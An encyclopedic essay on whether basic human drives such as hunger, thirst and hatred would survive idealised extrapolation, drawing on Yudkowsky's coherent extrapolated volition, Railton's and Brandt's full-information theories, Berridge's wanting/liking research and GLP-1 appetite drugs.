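# Basic human drives and what people would want under idealised extrapolation

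## What extrapolated volition is, and what it means to keep a drive

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want after specified improvements in their knowledge, thinking and character. The term comes from debates about what an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should aim for. Some proposals would have the AI act on people's extrapolated volition rather than on what they ask for. People also have drives that they did not acquire by reasoning, such as hunger, aggression, sexual desire and the wish for status. Whether an improved person would keep these drives is an open question, and the answer depends largely on what "improved" and "keep" mean.

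Extrapolated volition rests on a distinction between a decision and a volition. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains it with an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay published by an institute he helped found. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

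Yudkowsky gives several reasons why giving Fred box A would not help him. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and would regret his choice. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and he would have asked for box B had he known the diamond was there. These reasons agree in the case of the diamond, but they can conflict in the case of drives. A man who permanently loses his appetite may feel neither disappointment nor regret, because he no longer has the desire that would make him mind. He might still have refused the change had he understood it beforehand, so his contentment afterwards is poor evidence that he wanted it.

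The boxes also make extrapolation look easier than it is. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. Learning a single fact would not be enough for Fred to answer. He would need years of education, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps more intelligence, and the various people he might become would not all write the same program. Yudkowsky uses "the dynamic" to mean the procedure that starts with facts about Fred and produces a verdict on his volition. Ideally, its output matches the result of actually upgrading Fred, for example by giving him new knowledge, having him think for a year, or letting him grow up for another fifty years. The AI would approximate this from a model of Fred's mind.

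### What each clause could do to a drive

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on humanity's extrapolated wishes where they agree with one another. These are the wishes we would have if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up farther together.

"Knew more" adds facts, which could weaken a drive's pull toward something harmful. A thirsty man who learns that the water is foul may no longer want to drink it, but he will still be thirsty. "Thought faster", which Yudkowsky extends to thinking better, mostly changes how a person satisfies a drive. In his example, someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The person's appetite for the banana stays the same. "Were more the people we wished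 we were" can change the drives themselves, because a person may wish to be without one. Fred, for example, hates a man called Steve but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. "Had grown up farther together" includes people's influence on each other, which a model of someone deciding alone in a padded cell would leave out. This would probably matter most for drives that concern other people, especially status, and less for thirst.

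A later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, appeared on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI. The restatement keeps the added knowledge and better thinking but replaces the third clause with perfect self-knowledge and better self-control or a better ability to modify oneself. Its short list of conditions also leaves out growing up together.

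The new wording matters for drives because the 2004 clause moves a person toward their own ideal, while the Arbital clause gives them tools they may leave unused. Someone who overeats and wishes they did not could use more self-control to decline a second helping while feeling the same hunger, or use self-modification to reduce the hunger. Arbital concedes that self-control raises a further question about which parts of a self should control which others. The worry is fair, because a dieter's resolve is not obviously more a part of who they are than their appetite is, and the word "control" already favours the resolve.

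Yudkowsky adds three measures of how far an extrapolation deserves trust, and admits that they are ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability, which is low if a person is certain to want a banana tomorrow and higher if there is a 30% chance that they will. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would complain if they didn't get the banana but wouldn't want it if they did. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument first, and at long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. Someone's wish to eat less salt after talking with a doctor is at short distance. A wish to become a creature that never eats may be at such a long distance that the present person could not check it.

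Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, without strong opposition. It differs from a majority vote because a slight, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. Arbital's illustration is that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips (a stock example of what an AI with a badly chosen goal could do), while no pizza topping has such wide support. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. People will often agree on some questions about drives but not others. For example, they could agree that nobody should starve but never agree on whether to keep appetite.

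The 2004 rules also make it easier to forbid than to command. Suppose there were an 80% chance that our remote descendants would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a weak reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Such a rule favours the drives we already have, because abolishing one throughout humanity would be a specific change that needs wide agreement and that a determined minority could block. This protection is unreliable, though, because within two days Yudkowsky had revised the essay and demoted the rules about coherence and influence to auxiliary ones, which the first version of the procedure might or might not include.

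### Drives, urges and what they are for

A drive is an evolved human motive, such as hunger or the wish for status, that recurs without anyone choosing it. An urge is the impulse to act that a drive produces at a given moment, such as wanting to eat the bread on the table. A person can keep a drive while resisting every urge it produces, or while feeling few urges because they avoid bakeries.

Psychologists used to define "drive" more narrowly. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) recounts that from about 1900 to the 1970s they mostly took a drive to be an unpleasant state that pushes an animal to act until the state ends. On that view, food is rewarding because it ends the discomfort. The experiments Berridge collects fit this view badly. Dogs that received their daily calories by vein kept eating their usual amounts and grew obese. Hungry rats ran to a place where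 they could drink milk, but walked slowly to a place where they expected it to go straight into their stomachs. Berridge concludes that hunger works mainly by making food more attractive, though he grants that intense hunger is unpleasant. If he is right, ending the discomfort of hunger is different from ending hunger itself, and someone might want only the former.

Nobody has settled how many drives there are. Aunger and Curtis (2013), in *The Anatomy of Motivation*, catalogued twenty of the best-known lists of human motives. Counts in this literature range from three to 44. Only five motives (affiliation, curiosity, self-assertion, sex and nurture) appear on a majority of the lists, and hunger, surprisingly, is not one of them. About a third of the motives appear on only one list.

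Aunger and Curtis then deduce their own list of fifteen drives from the tasks that humans had to manage in order to survive and reproduce: lust, hunger, comfort, fear, disgust, attract, love, nurture, create, hoard, affiliate, status, justice, curiosity and play. They leave out aggression, and use it as their example of circular reasoning, in which a theorist explains aggressive behaviour by an aggression drive and then cites the behaviour as proof of the drive. Their scheme treats fighting, like freezing and fleeing, as a tactic that serves fear. This is one deduction from evolutionary premises, and others would divide the drives differently, but it raises a doubt about whether aggression is a drive at all, which does not arise for hunger. If aggression is a means to other ends, a person could give it up and keep all the motives behind it.

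CEV does not require an agreed list of human drives. Yudkowsky speaks of "hundreds of drives" and uses the number to argue against giving an AI a short list of moral principles. Suppose that what people care about is a sum of components, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) and so on up to, say, U₂₄₅(x), and that programmers give an AI rough copies of the first ten, V₁(x) to V₁₀(x). The AI will go wrong wherever a copy differs from its original, and it will ignore everything from U₁₁ onward. Yudkowsky says that human psychology does not run on utility functions, so the sum is only an illustration, but it explains why he wants the AI to work from human minds rather than from anyone's list of drives.

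Evolution explains why people have drives, but Yudkowsky's short essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) argues against inferring that a fully informed person would pursue what the drives are for. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, yet before the twentieth century no human being had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which measures an organism's success in spreading its genes, including the copies that its relatives carry. Selection could not give our ancestors that goal, but it did give them brains that found certain things rewarding, which in ancestral conditions tended to go with having descendants. An animal that likes the taste of apples learns how to get more of them, without needing to foresee that sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat that helps it survive the winter and mate in spring. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to obtain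 food and sex, with no thought of gene copies, and their descendants invented contraception, which lets people have sex without reproducing.

*Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* makes the same point about taste. A liking for sugar and fat once led people to the scarcest and most critical foods. In rich countries calories are now plentiful and often harmful, but the liking hasn't changed.

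Learning where hunger came from would therefore not turn Fred's appetite into a wish for descendants. It might still weaken the appetite; the essay shows only that it need not. The essay also refutes the argument that hunger is worth keeping because anyone without it would starve. An agent that valued only reproduction, and knew it had to eat to reproduce, would eat. Hunger is indispensable to creatures that can't be relied on to reason this way and act on it, which includes actual people but may not include idealised ones.

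### Wanting and liking

Even a single drive has parts that a person could keep or lose separately. Berridge distinguishes "liking", the pleasure reaction to receiving a reward, from "wanting", the process that makes a reward and its cues attractive and so produces urges. He puts both words in quotation marks because these reactions can occur without conscious feeling. "Wanting" also differs from everyday wanting, which means having a goal and depends on beliefs about what an action will bring.

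For the key experiment, researchers needed a way to measure pleasure in a rat. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats make similar faces, so experimenters put the taste directly into the rat's mouth and watch its face. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, a paper on the brain circuits of eating, explains that they bypass ordinary meals because how much an animal chooses to eat depends on its motivation as well as its pleasure.

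Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that most researchers in the 1980s, themselves included, believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure of rewards. Berridge and his colleagues tested this by destroying 98–99% of the dopamine in two regions of rats' brains, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum. The rats never again voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but their faces showed normal "liking" when a sweet solution reached their mouths. They could also learn to dislike the taste, and a drug that didn't act through dopamine increased their "liking", so their expressions still reflected pleasure and were not just reflexes. Stimulating the dopamine system, by contrast, made rats pursue and eat more food without liking it more.

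Studies of people also support the distinction between wanting and liking. Suppressing dopamine lowers people's ratings of how much they want a reward, but not of how much they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they were apathetic about such things. *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, a 2026 brain-imaging study, found that one region responded most to a cue that juice was coming and another to the juice itself. This fits the distinction, but the paper calls that interpretation inferential because participants did not rate how much they enjoyed the juice.

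Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, disagrees and calls the dissociation "apparent". On his theory, genes specify a goal, such as a sweet taste, and this explains both why an animal works to get it and the emotion it feels when it does. That may be an economical arrangement for evolution to produce, but economy could only help explain how wanting and liking came to be joined. The rats that enjoyed sugar but would not cross a cage for it still need explaining, so the distinction seems safe enough to use.

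In extrapolation, "keeping hunger" is ambiguous, because a person might wish to keep the pleasure of eating but lose the urge to eat at every bakery they pass. They might also be wrong about their urges. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They pressed the cocaine button more often, but insisted that they had sampled both equally and that both delivered placebo. An AI that asked such people about their urges would get a sincere but false answer, which is one reason Yudkowsky's procedure starts from a model of the mind rather than an interview.

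The clause "knew more" also has a complication. Berridge describes rats that had learned to shrink from a lever because its appearance meant a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea. Experimenters then used drugs to make the rats lose sodium overnight, which had never happened to them before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, before they had tasted the salt in their new state. Everything they had learned about the lever was bad, but a change in their bodies was enough to reverse the urge. It would be rash to generalise from an appetite for salt to a desire for status, but if some human urges depend on bodily state in this way, learning more facts may not change them.

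### Three questions about one drive

The full-information test is a simpler philosophical idea related to CEV. It counts a desire as good or rational only if it survives vivid knowledge of all relevant facts. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed well-known versions. The test resembles the first clause of CEV on its own. The third clause draws on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to crave a drug. A person endorses a desire if they accept it as their own on reflection, and disowns it if they reject it. As Yudkowsky puts it, "We may want things we don't want to want". A drive can therefore survive full information but be disowned on reflection. For example, someone addicted to a drug may learn everything about it and still crave it while wishing they did not.

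To ask whether a drive "survives" idealisation is then to ask at least three things:

1. Would the idealised person still have the drive?
2. Would that person want the actual person to have it, or to satisfy it?
3. Should the drive carry weight while the extrapolation runs?

The answers can differ for hunger. An idealised Fred with excellent foresight and self-control eats because he knows he must, so he doesn't need hunger and may have got rid of it. The actual Fred forgets meals when he is busy. The idealised Fred would be reckless to recommend that he live without hunger, because the rats without dopamine did not feed themselves even though they still found sugar pleasant. So the idealised Fred may lack the drive himself and still want the actual Fred to have it.

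Having a drive is also different from satisfying it. Suppose the idealised Fred enjoys his appetite and keeps it, but the actual Fred must fast before an operation in the morning. The idealised Fred wants the actual Fred to remain someone who gets hungry, but to eat nothing tonight. The pleasure of eating also doesn't determine what would satisfy Fred in the way he wants. Arbital's list of unhelpful ways to feed someone, for example, includes giving a vegetarian the pepperoni pizza that would taste best to them.

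The question of weight is the least obvious of the three, and Yudkowsky makes it a separate step. Before working out Fred's volition, the dynamic has to settle the question "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" Suppose Fred is on hunger strike. He is hungry, doesn't want to lose his hunger for good, and looks forward to eating when the strike is over. But he would object if someone working out what he really wanted to do about the strike let his hunger count. Counting it at full strength might change the answer from going on to stopping. Someone can also want to be rid of a drive and still want it to count. If Fred found meals tedious and would gladly lose his hunger, he might still want it counted in deciding how much food to send to strangers, for fear that a version of him without hunger would underrate theirs.

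But it is unclear whether the present Fred or the idealised Fred should decide what the extrapolation includes. The present Fred's hunger may influence his decision about whether hunger counts, while the idealised Fred exists only after the extrapolation has run, with hunger already included or left out. Yudkowsky replies that one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum, so programmers must choose a workable starting procedure, which can then revise itself. He allows that different starting procedures might settle at different end points, each the best by its own standard, and he accepts this so long as the result is a good place to live. Someone who wants to know whether a particular drive survives has less reason to accept it. Before Fred's modelled year of thinking begins, somebody must decide whether he gets hungry during it, and no wish of Fred's is available to guide that choice.

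## Hunger and thirst: what full information does to an appetite

Hunger and thirst are good test cases for full information because most of the relevant facts are about the body, and doctors already know many of them. Information is better at changing what a hungry or thirsty person wants to consume than at ending the hunger or thirst. Peter Railton's and Richard Brandt's versions of the full-information test help explain why. Drugs that reduce appetite now provide some evidence of what people choose when they can change the drive directly.

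### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. He is homesick, his stomach is upset, and he craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is also dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell by introspection. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen his dehydration.

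To find out what would be good for Lonnie, Railton imagines an improved version of him, Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, history and surroundings, and makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means. Lonnie-Plus can see that dehydration is causing much of the misery, what the milk would do, and that plenty of clear fluid would soon help, even with the homesickness. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids, and he counts Lonnie's present tastes among the facts to consider. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

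Railton writes that if Lonnie learned what the milk would do, he would no longer want his desire for milk "to be effective". This is a change in a second-order desire, and the craving for milk can continue alongside it. Railton accepts in general that a person may become convinced that full reflection does not support a desire and still have the desire, though they would probably feel that this counted against acting on it. Lonnie-Plus might want Lonnie to develop a desire for clear fluids, or might only want him to behave as if he had one. In the second case, Lonnie drinks water and still longs for milk. In both cases he still needs to drink, and nothing Lonnie-Plus knows is a reason for Lonnie to stop wanting to.

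Lonnie's craving does eventually change, though not because of information. In Railton's story, he gives in and drinks the milk, which makes him feel much worse. He then sees a sign for 7-Up and buys a bottle because it reminds him of home. He drinks several more that day and wakes up the next morning feeling much better. Over years of travel and similar bouts of illness, he comes to want clear drinks when he feels this way and to dislike the thought of milk, though he may never find out why. Railton calls this process the wants/interests mechanism, in which people tend, through trial and error, to keep the wants whose satisfaction leaves them better off.

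An extrapolation could therefore give Lonnie different appetites depending on whether it added knowledge or experience. If it told him everything about dehydration, he might disown his craving for milk but still feel it, whereas another ten years of travel might remove the craving. The 2004 formula for CEV includes both knowing more and growing up further, but gives little detail on how to combine them.

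People don't reliably learn their interests from experience either. Railton thinks many people live a normal life without ever recognising some of their most basic interests. He mentions sugar, whose consumption was still rising in 1986 even in societies that recognised it as a health hazard. Part of the explanation, he says, must lie in how human bodies respond to sugar. Such an appetite can persist despite public knowledge of the harm and a lifetime of experience with food.

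### Why Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie

Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus, the idealised Lonnie, would want to want if he were in Lonnie's place, with Lonnie's body and Lonnie's ignorance. What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself may not show what Lonnie needs, because idealisation changes a person's needs. Railton's example is information. A fully informed person wants no more information, since there is none left to have, but he could still think that his uninformed self should want to learn more. Similarly, if Lonnie-Plus has just had a drink, he wants nothing from the fridge, but Lonnie may still need to drink.

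Railton admits that Lonnie-Plus may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside when he imagines being Lonnie. He compares this to a measurement problem in which the instrument disturbs what it should measure. Giving someone unlimited knowledge may alter the wants that the exercise was meant to reveal.

He partly answers this by saying that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus, in wanting them for him, only detects those facts. Railton compares an ideally informed physicist who judges that a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium has a probability of one fifth. The physicist is right because of the laws of physics, which do not depend on the judgement. If this is correct, one could in principle leave out the imaginary adviser and work from facts about Lonnie and a theory of how people's desires change with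 their beliefs. That would suit thirst better than matters of taste, because a doctor can discover that Lonnie is dehydrated without simulating an improved Lonnie, but no examination of the body settles whether someone should learn to like oysters.

Railton uses another traveller, Tad, to argue that these facts can explain outcomes. Tad is in the same condition as Lonnie, but he wants clear fluids, drinks them and recovers. Both men did what they wanted, so acting on their wants cannot explain why only Tad recovered. Tad recovered because what he wanted was in his interests, whether he knew about dehydration or was just lucky. Only believing that it was in his interests would not have helped, as Lonnie's case shows.

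Railton's account also bears on coherence, because he expects people to agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike, for example in their basic motives, and where trial and error works well. Thirst meets both conditions. He does not claim to have confirmed this prediction, but if it is right, people should agree much more about clean water than about careers under extrapolation. They could still disagree about whether anyone should go on getting thirsty, even if they agreed that people should have something to drink.

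### Why facts do not argue anyone out of hunger

Learning about milk can weaken a desire for milk because the desire depends partly on beliefs about milk, but hunger does not seem to depend on beliefs in this way. Matthen argues in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* that hunger is an underived desire to eat, one that a person does not reach by reasoning from some other desire. Someone who wants to catch a bus to get to work will lose interest in the bus on learning that the office is closed, but a hungry person has no comparable premise that a new fact could disprove.

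Matthen distinguishes two systems that work together when an animal eats. Taste and smell, with the pleasure and disgust that accompany them, evaluate particular foods and so influence what it eats. Appetite responds to the state of the body and influences when and how much it eats. Full information can obviously affect how a person evaluates a food, since they can learn that the creamy sauce has gone off. It can't affect appetite in this way, because a person can be hungry without having noticed anything about the food. The story of Lonnie fits this division, since the facts count against drinking milk but not against drinking altogether.

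Facts can still stop a hungry person from eating. Matthen imagines being hungry at one o'clock, having had only coffee since seven, with a PhD examination about to start. He wants to eat but waits because he recognises a compelling reason to, though he is still hungry. In a variation, he is so absorbed in a difficult paper that he doesn't notice his hunger, and it has no effect on what he does. An idealised person who could concentrate very well might arrange to be in that state often, but they would still have the drive.

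Not everyone accepts that hunger is an underived desire. Matthen reports that Tim Schroeder treats it as derived from a standing desire to keep the body's energy stores level, which Schroeder attributes to the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. Patrick Butlin denies that hunger is a desire at all, because he thinks it works more indirectly, by changing what an animal finds rewarding. These disagreements matter less here than they might seem to, because on Schroeder's view the derivation does not depend on the person's reasoning, so learning new facts would not interrupt it, and on Butlin's view there is no desire for the facts to correct.

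Matthen's account suggests one way a person could lose hunger without losing anything they have reason to want. Following Stephen Schiffer, he notes that someone who is not hungry now would acquire a good reason to eat if they became hungry, even if nothing else about them changed. Hunger itself supplies that reason, so the reason disappears when the hunger does. The person's body would still need energy, and they may still have other reasons to eat, such as company. They would also lose a means of learning. In Matthen's example, a hungry visitor to a strange city wanders down an obscure street, finds something delicious and becomes more likely to return there when hungry. A visitor without hunger would need some other reason to remember the street.

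### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In Brandt's version of the test, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), a desire is rational if it could survive a procedure he calls cognitive psychotherapy, and irrational otherwise. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, quotes his definition of the procedure, in which the person confronts their desires with relevant information "by repeatedly representing it, in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time".

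The name is misleading, because Brandt excludes much of what a therapist would do. He allows no praise or blame, no rewards or punishments, no appeal to anyone's prestige and no relaxation exercises. These could introduce someone else's values, and Brandt wants only facts and logic to affect the desire. He requires only the facts that the science of the day accepts and those that publicly accessible evidence supports. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of lecture notes, explains that "ideally vivid" means that the person takes in the information while alert, in detail and without doubting it. The notes also raise the question of why Brandt should stop at available facts. A traveller who lived before anyone understood dehydration could have passed Brandt's test and still craved milk, even though the milk would have harmed him.

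Brandt expects the procedure to work because he thinks that people learn many of their desires by association and can unlearn them. The philosopher Adrian Piper sets out the mechanisms in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Something can lose its attraction when a person comes to associate it with unpleasant experiences, or when the pleasant experiences that used to accompany it stop. Most important for Brandt is discrimination, in which the person reminds themselves how the thing they like differs from similar things. He looks for four kinds of mistake:

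- Some desires depend on false beliefs. Piper imagines someone who wants to become a stockbroker to satisfy their parents' wish for their financial security, then discovers that the parents care more about whether they are happy.
- Advertising or cultural prejudice produces others in people who have never tried the thing in question, such as a dislike of a low-prestige job that is satisfying in practice.
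- People also generalise from untypical cases, as when someone whom a dog once bit expects every dog to bite.
- Severe deprivation early in life may leave an exaggerated desire behind it, for instance a drive to accumulate money after a childhood in poverty.

Appetites for particular foods can involve mistakes like these. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the same book, Piper describes an infant who learns to associate condensed milk with being cared for. As an adult, the person craves condensed milk so strongly that the craving crowds out friendship and other sources of comfort. Brandt would call the craving irrational because it rests on mistaking an accidental childhood association between condensed milk and care for a necessary one. Successful treatment would correct the learned association, but the adult would still want care and presumably still get hungry.

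Desires caused by past deprivation are a harder case. Someone who often went without food as a child may hoard it as an adult, and Brandt would have them reflect that the shortage is over. Piper doubts that such reflection reliably works. Thinking about childhood poverty may strengthen a desire for wealth by giving the person a reason to congratulate themselves, or the desire may be too deep in their character to remove. The same could be true of the desire to hoard food.

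Brandt's test works by undoing learning, so it can do little to ordinary hunger and thirst, which nobody learned. These desires seem to pass, but only because Brandt defines a rational desire as one that is not irrational. He accepts that some desires learned firmly at an early age will resist every fact, and says, "By my definition these qualify as rational." Sennett objects that the desire of a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger would then also count as rational. One could reply that the eater has not really appreciated the facts, but Sennett answers that this is speculation at best, and at worst assumes what Brandt needs to prove.

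Sennett suggests a better classification, in which facts weaken some desires, create or strengthen others, and have no effect on the rest, which one could call non-rational. Hunger and the compulsive eater's craving probably both belong in this last group. This is better than calling both rational, but it means the full-information test cannot distinguish them. Most people accept their hunger on reflection, whereas many compulsive eaters wish their cravings would stop. Drawing that distinction requires second-order desires, which Brandt's test leaves out.

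Brandt also worried that his test might count too many desires as irrational. Almost any learned liking, such as a liking for Christmas carols or affection for one's mother, might fade a little if a person kept reminding themselves how its object differs from whatever first made it attractive. He answers that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". Piper objects that "would" still describes an imagined situation, so Brandt has not separated desires that would fade from those that could conceivably fade. This objection seems too quick. A lump of sugar would dissolve in tea and a pebble would not, even though anyone can imagine a dissolving pebble. There is likewise a fact about whether someone's craving for condensed milk would fade. But learning that fact may require running the treatment, and an AI that extrapolated from a model of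 someone's mind would be predicting the results of a treatment that nobody had undergone.

### Facts that spoil dinner

The worry so far has been that information does too little to appetite. Allan Gibbard raised the opposite worry in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), that vivid information can destroy appetites that have nothing wrong with them. Many people enjoy dining in company. If one of them kept vividly in mind what was going on in everyone's digestive tract, they might lose the wish to eat with others, without having made any factual error. By Brandt's standard, the wish to dine in company would then be irrational, which is hard to believe.

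Brandt would find it hard to dismiss the digestive facts as irrelevant. According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Brandt's patient must represent every item of information that stands to have a specific effect on their desires, and the digestive facts have such an effect. To exclude them, Brandt would need a standard of relevance that did not depend on how facts affect desires, and the obvious candidates (that the facts give no good reason to avoid the table, for example) bring back the evaluative language he wanted to avoid. He could instead accept the result and call dining in company an irrational but harmless pleasure. That is consistent, but then calling a pleasure irrational does not give anyone enough reason to give it up.

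Railton's version handles this case better. The informed diner may have lost all appetite for company, but what matters is what they want for the ordinary diner, who isn't thinking about digestion and is having a good time. The informed diner can recommend going to dinner and concentrating on the conversation. This reply works only if the informed diner can set their own disgust aside, and Railton doubted that an idealised person always could. Someone nauseated by the sight of food may give poor advice about eating. An AI that used such advisers would need to check whether their advice reflected what would be good for the ordinary person or only their own revulsion.

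One could instead imagine an informed diner tough enough to know everything about digestion and still enjoy their soup. The MIT notes describe the problem with this move in a challenge they credit to Don Loeb. What is good for a person should depend both on their own desires and on how well informed they are, and Loeb argues that full-information theories cannot meet both requirements. Brandt stays close to the actual person but limits what they can know, while Railton allows unlimited knowledge but counts the desires of an idealised self. A diner whom no fact could disgust may have little in common with the actual person deciding about dinner.

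Velleman objects that a person can't have a fact vividly in mind without representing it in some way, such as in words or pictures, and that different representations of the same fact can affect desire differently. Requiring vividness doesn't determine which representation to use. A meat-eater could learn about a steak from a table of nutrients, a photograph of it sizzling or a film of the slaughterhouse. All three might be accurate, but the meat-eater might want the steak after seeing the photograph and not after seeing the film.

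If a defender requires the person to see every accurate representation, the order could matter, since a photograph of a steak looks different to someone who has just watched the film. Railton hopes that one could build up full information from many small changes in belief, but concedes that this assumes the order "is not in the end significant", which he calls a big "if". The MIT notes' conditions of alertness, detail and freedom from doubt don't help to choose between the photograph and the film, because both can meet them.

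A more modest reply is to run the extrapolation with many representations and trust only the results that they share. Lonnie should end up drinking clear fluids whether he learns about dehydration from a diagram or a lecture, because the state of his body limits what a sensible adviser could recommend. The meat-eater might end up with different desires each time. In Yudkowsky's terms, the meat-eater's result has a large spread, and an AI should be reluctant to act on it. This method reduces the danger of imposing the result of a single presentation on people, but it leaves many questions about food unanswered. The objection has less force for bare hunger and thirst, since a film may put someone off steak, and perhaps off dinner, but they will probably want to eat something by the next day.

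### What people do when they can turn hunger down

Drugs can now reduce hunger, which information mostly cannot do. Semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) and similar drugs imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. They slow the emptying of the stomach and act on parts of the brain that regulate appetite. People who take them want less food without having learned anything new about it. Many had known for years that eating less would be good for their health, but knowing this had not made them less hungry.

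People who take the drugs still eat meals, though usually smaller ones. Choosing such a drug is therefore consistent with wanting less hunger, but is not evidence of wanting none.

Users' reports about "food noise", meaning persistent, unwelcome thoughts about food, are more relevant to the question. Some users say that the drug has quietened these thoughts and that they are glad. Such reports are weak evidence about users in general, because people may misremember how they felt before treatment, and those still taking a drug are more likely to be pleased with it than those who have stopped.

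Being glad to lose such thoughts, wanting to lose hunger and wanting to lose the pleasure of eating are three different attitudes. Because wanting is separate from liking, someone could welcome an end to thinking about biscuits all afternoon and still hope to enjoy one. Some users complain that food has lost its appeal, but this is hard to interpret without knowing whether they were nauseated at the time, since nausea can reduce both appetite and enjoyment of food. Researchers could usefully ask people separately about urges between meals, hunger before meals and enjoyment during them, and then ask which of these they wanted back.

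Many people stop taking the drugs, which are expensive and can cause nausea. Either would be reason enough to stop, so stopping doesn't show that they missed their hunger. Someone who stops because of the price may want a smaller appetite as much as ever.

What people do after stopping the drug is also hard to interpret. They often regain weight, and Matthen's description of appetite suggests a reason. When body fat falls below its usual level, hunger increases beyond what is needed to replace the energy just used. People may therefore eat more because they are hungrier, without having decided that they prefer a large appetite. If they start the drug again, they may be rejecting the extra hunger, the extra weight or both.

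The decision to start has the same ambiguity. Most people take these drugs to lose weight or control diabetes, and a smaller appetite is the means. Some may welcome it for its own sake, but others may put up with it as Lonnie might put up with clear fluids while wishing for milk. To tell which, researchers would have to ask people whether they would still choose less hunger if it made no difference to their weight or health. A cheap drug without side effects, which AI systems might help devise, would make the choice easier to study. Researchers would still have to decide when to ask, because people judging hunger feel little of it on the drug and a great deal just after stopping. The best people to ask would be those who had lived both ways long enough to get used to each.

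Losing hunger entirely would be a much larger change than any of these people have chosen. They would have to rely on memory, habit or a timetable for every meal, and they would lose the pleasure that hunger adds to food. An idealised person who never forgot to eat might not mind the timetable. But the people who take these drugs are ordinary patients, many of whom have more appetite than is good for them. Their choices support the narrower claim that some people would reduce their hunger if they could safely and cheaply. An AI that acted on this would help those who asked for a smaller appetite and leave everyone else's appetite unchanged.

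## Hatred and aggression: the case of Fred and Steve

On reflection, most people would probably keep at least some of their hunger, but many wish they did not have their hatreds. In his 2004 essay on CEV, Yudkowsky examines hatred more closely than any other desire. In the first version of his example, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky says that killing Steve on Fred's behalf would not count as helping Fred. The second version is harder because Fred has decided to kill Steve, on the grounds that Steve hurts other people and somebody needs to stop him.

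### What the AI finds in Fred's mind

Yudkowsky imagines looking inside Fred's mind to check this explanation. Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy, a figure from his islands' beliefs, who hates nobody. In a model of Fred's growth over the coming years, this hope gets stronger even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth. The history of his decision shows that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that the talk of protecting people is a rationalisation. If his hatred weakened, Fred would reject the plan and be horrified that he had made it.

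Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. He places this result at medium distance, because today's Fred would take a lot of persuading. He suspects that people who routinely modified their own minds would see the distance as shorter. To them, Fred's regret after losing his hatred would resemble his regret after opening the box without the diamond.

The comparison with the boxes needs some care, because the fact that Fred would drop the plan if he hated Steve less proves little on its own. Many desires would disappear along with the feeling behind them. If Fred loved his daughter less, he might not want to sit up with her when she was ill, and he might look back on those nights as a waste. That wouldn't show that he doesn't want to sit up with her now. The difference is that Fred hopes to stop hating people but doesn't hope to love his daughter less. His hope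 justifies modelling a Fred with less hatred, and the horror this Fred feels at the plan then confirms that it depended on something he had already rejected.

Steve may also really be hurting people. If so, Fred might still want someone to stop Steve even if he no longer hated him, perhaps with a warning or a locked door. The extrapolation removes Fred's wish to kill Steve but doesn't settle what to do about him.

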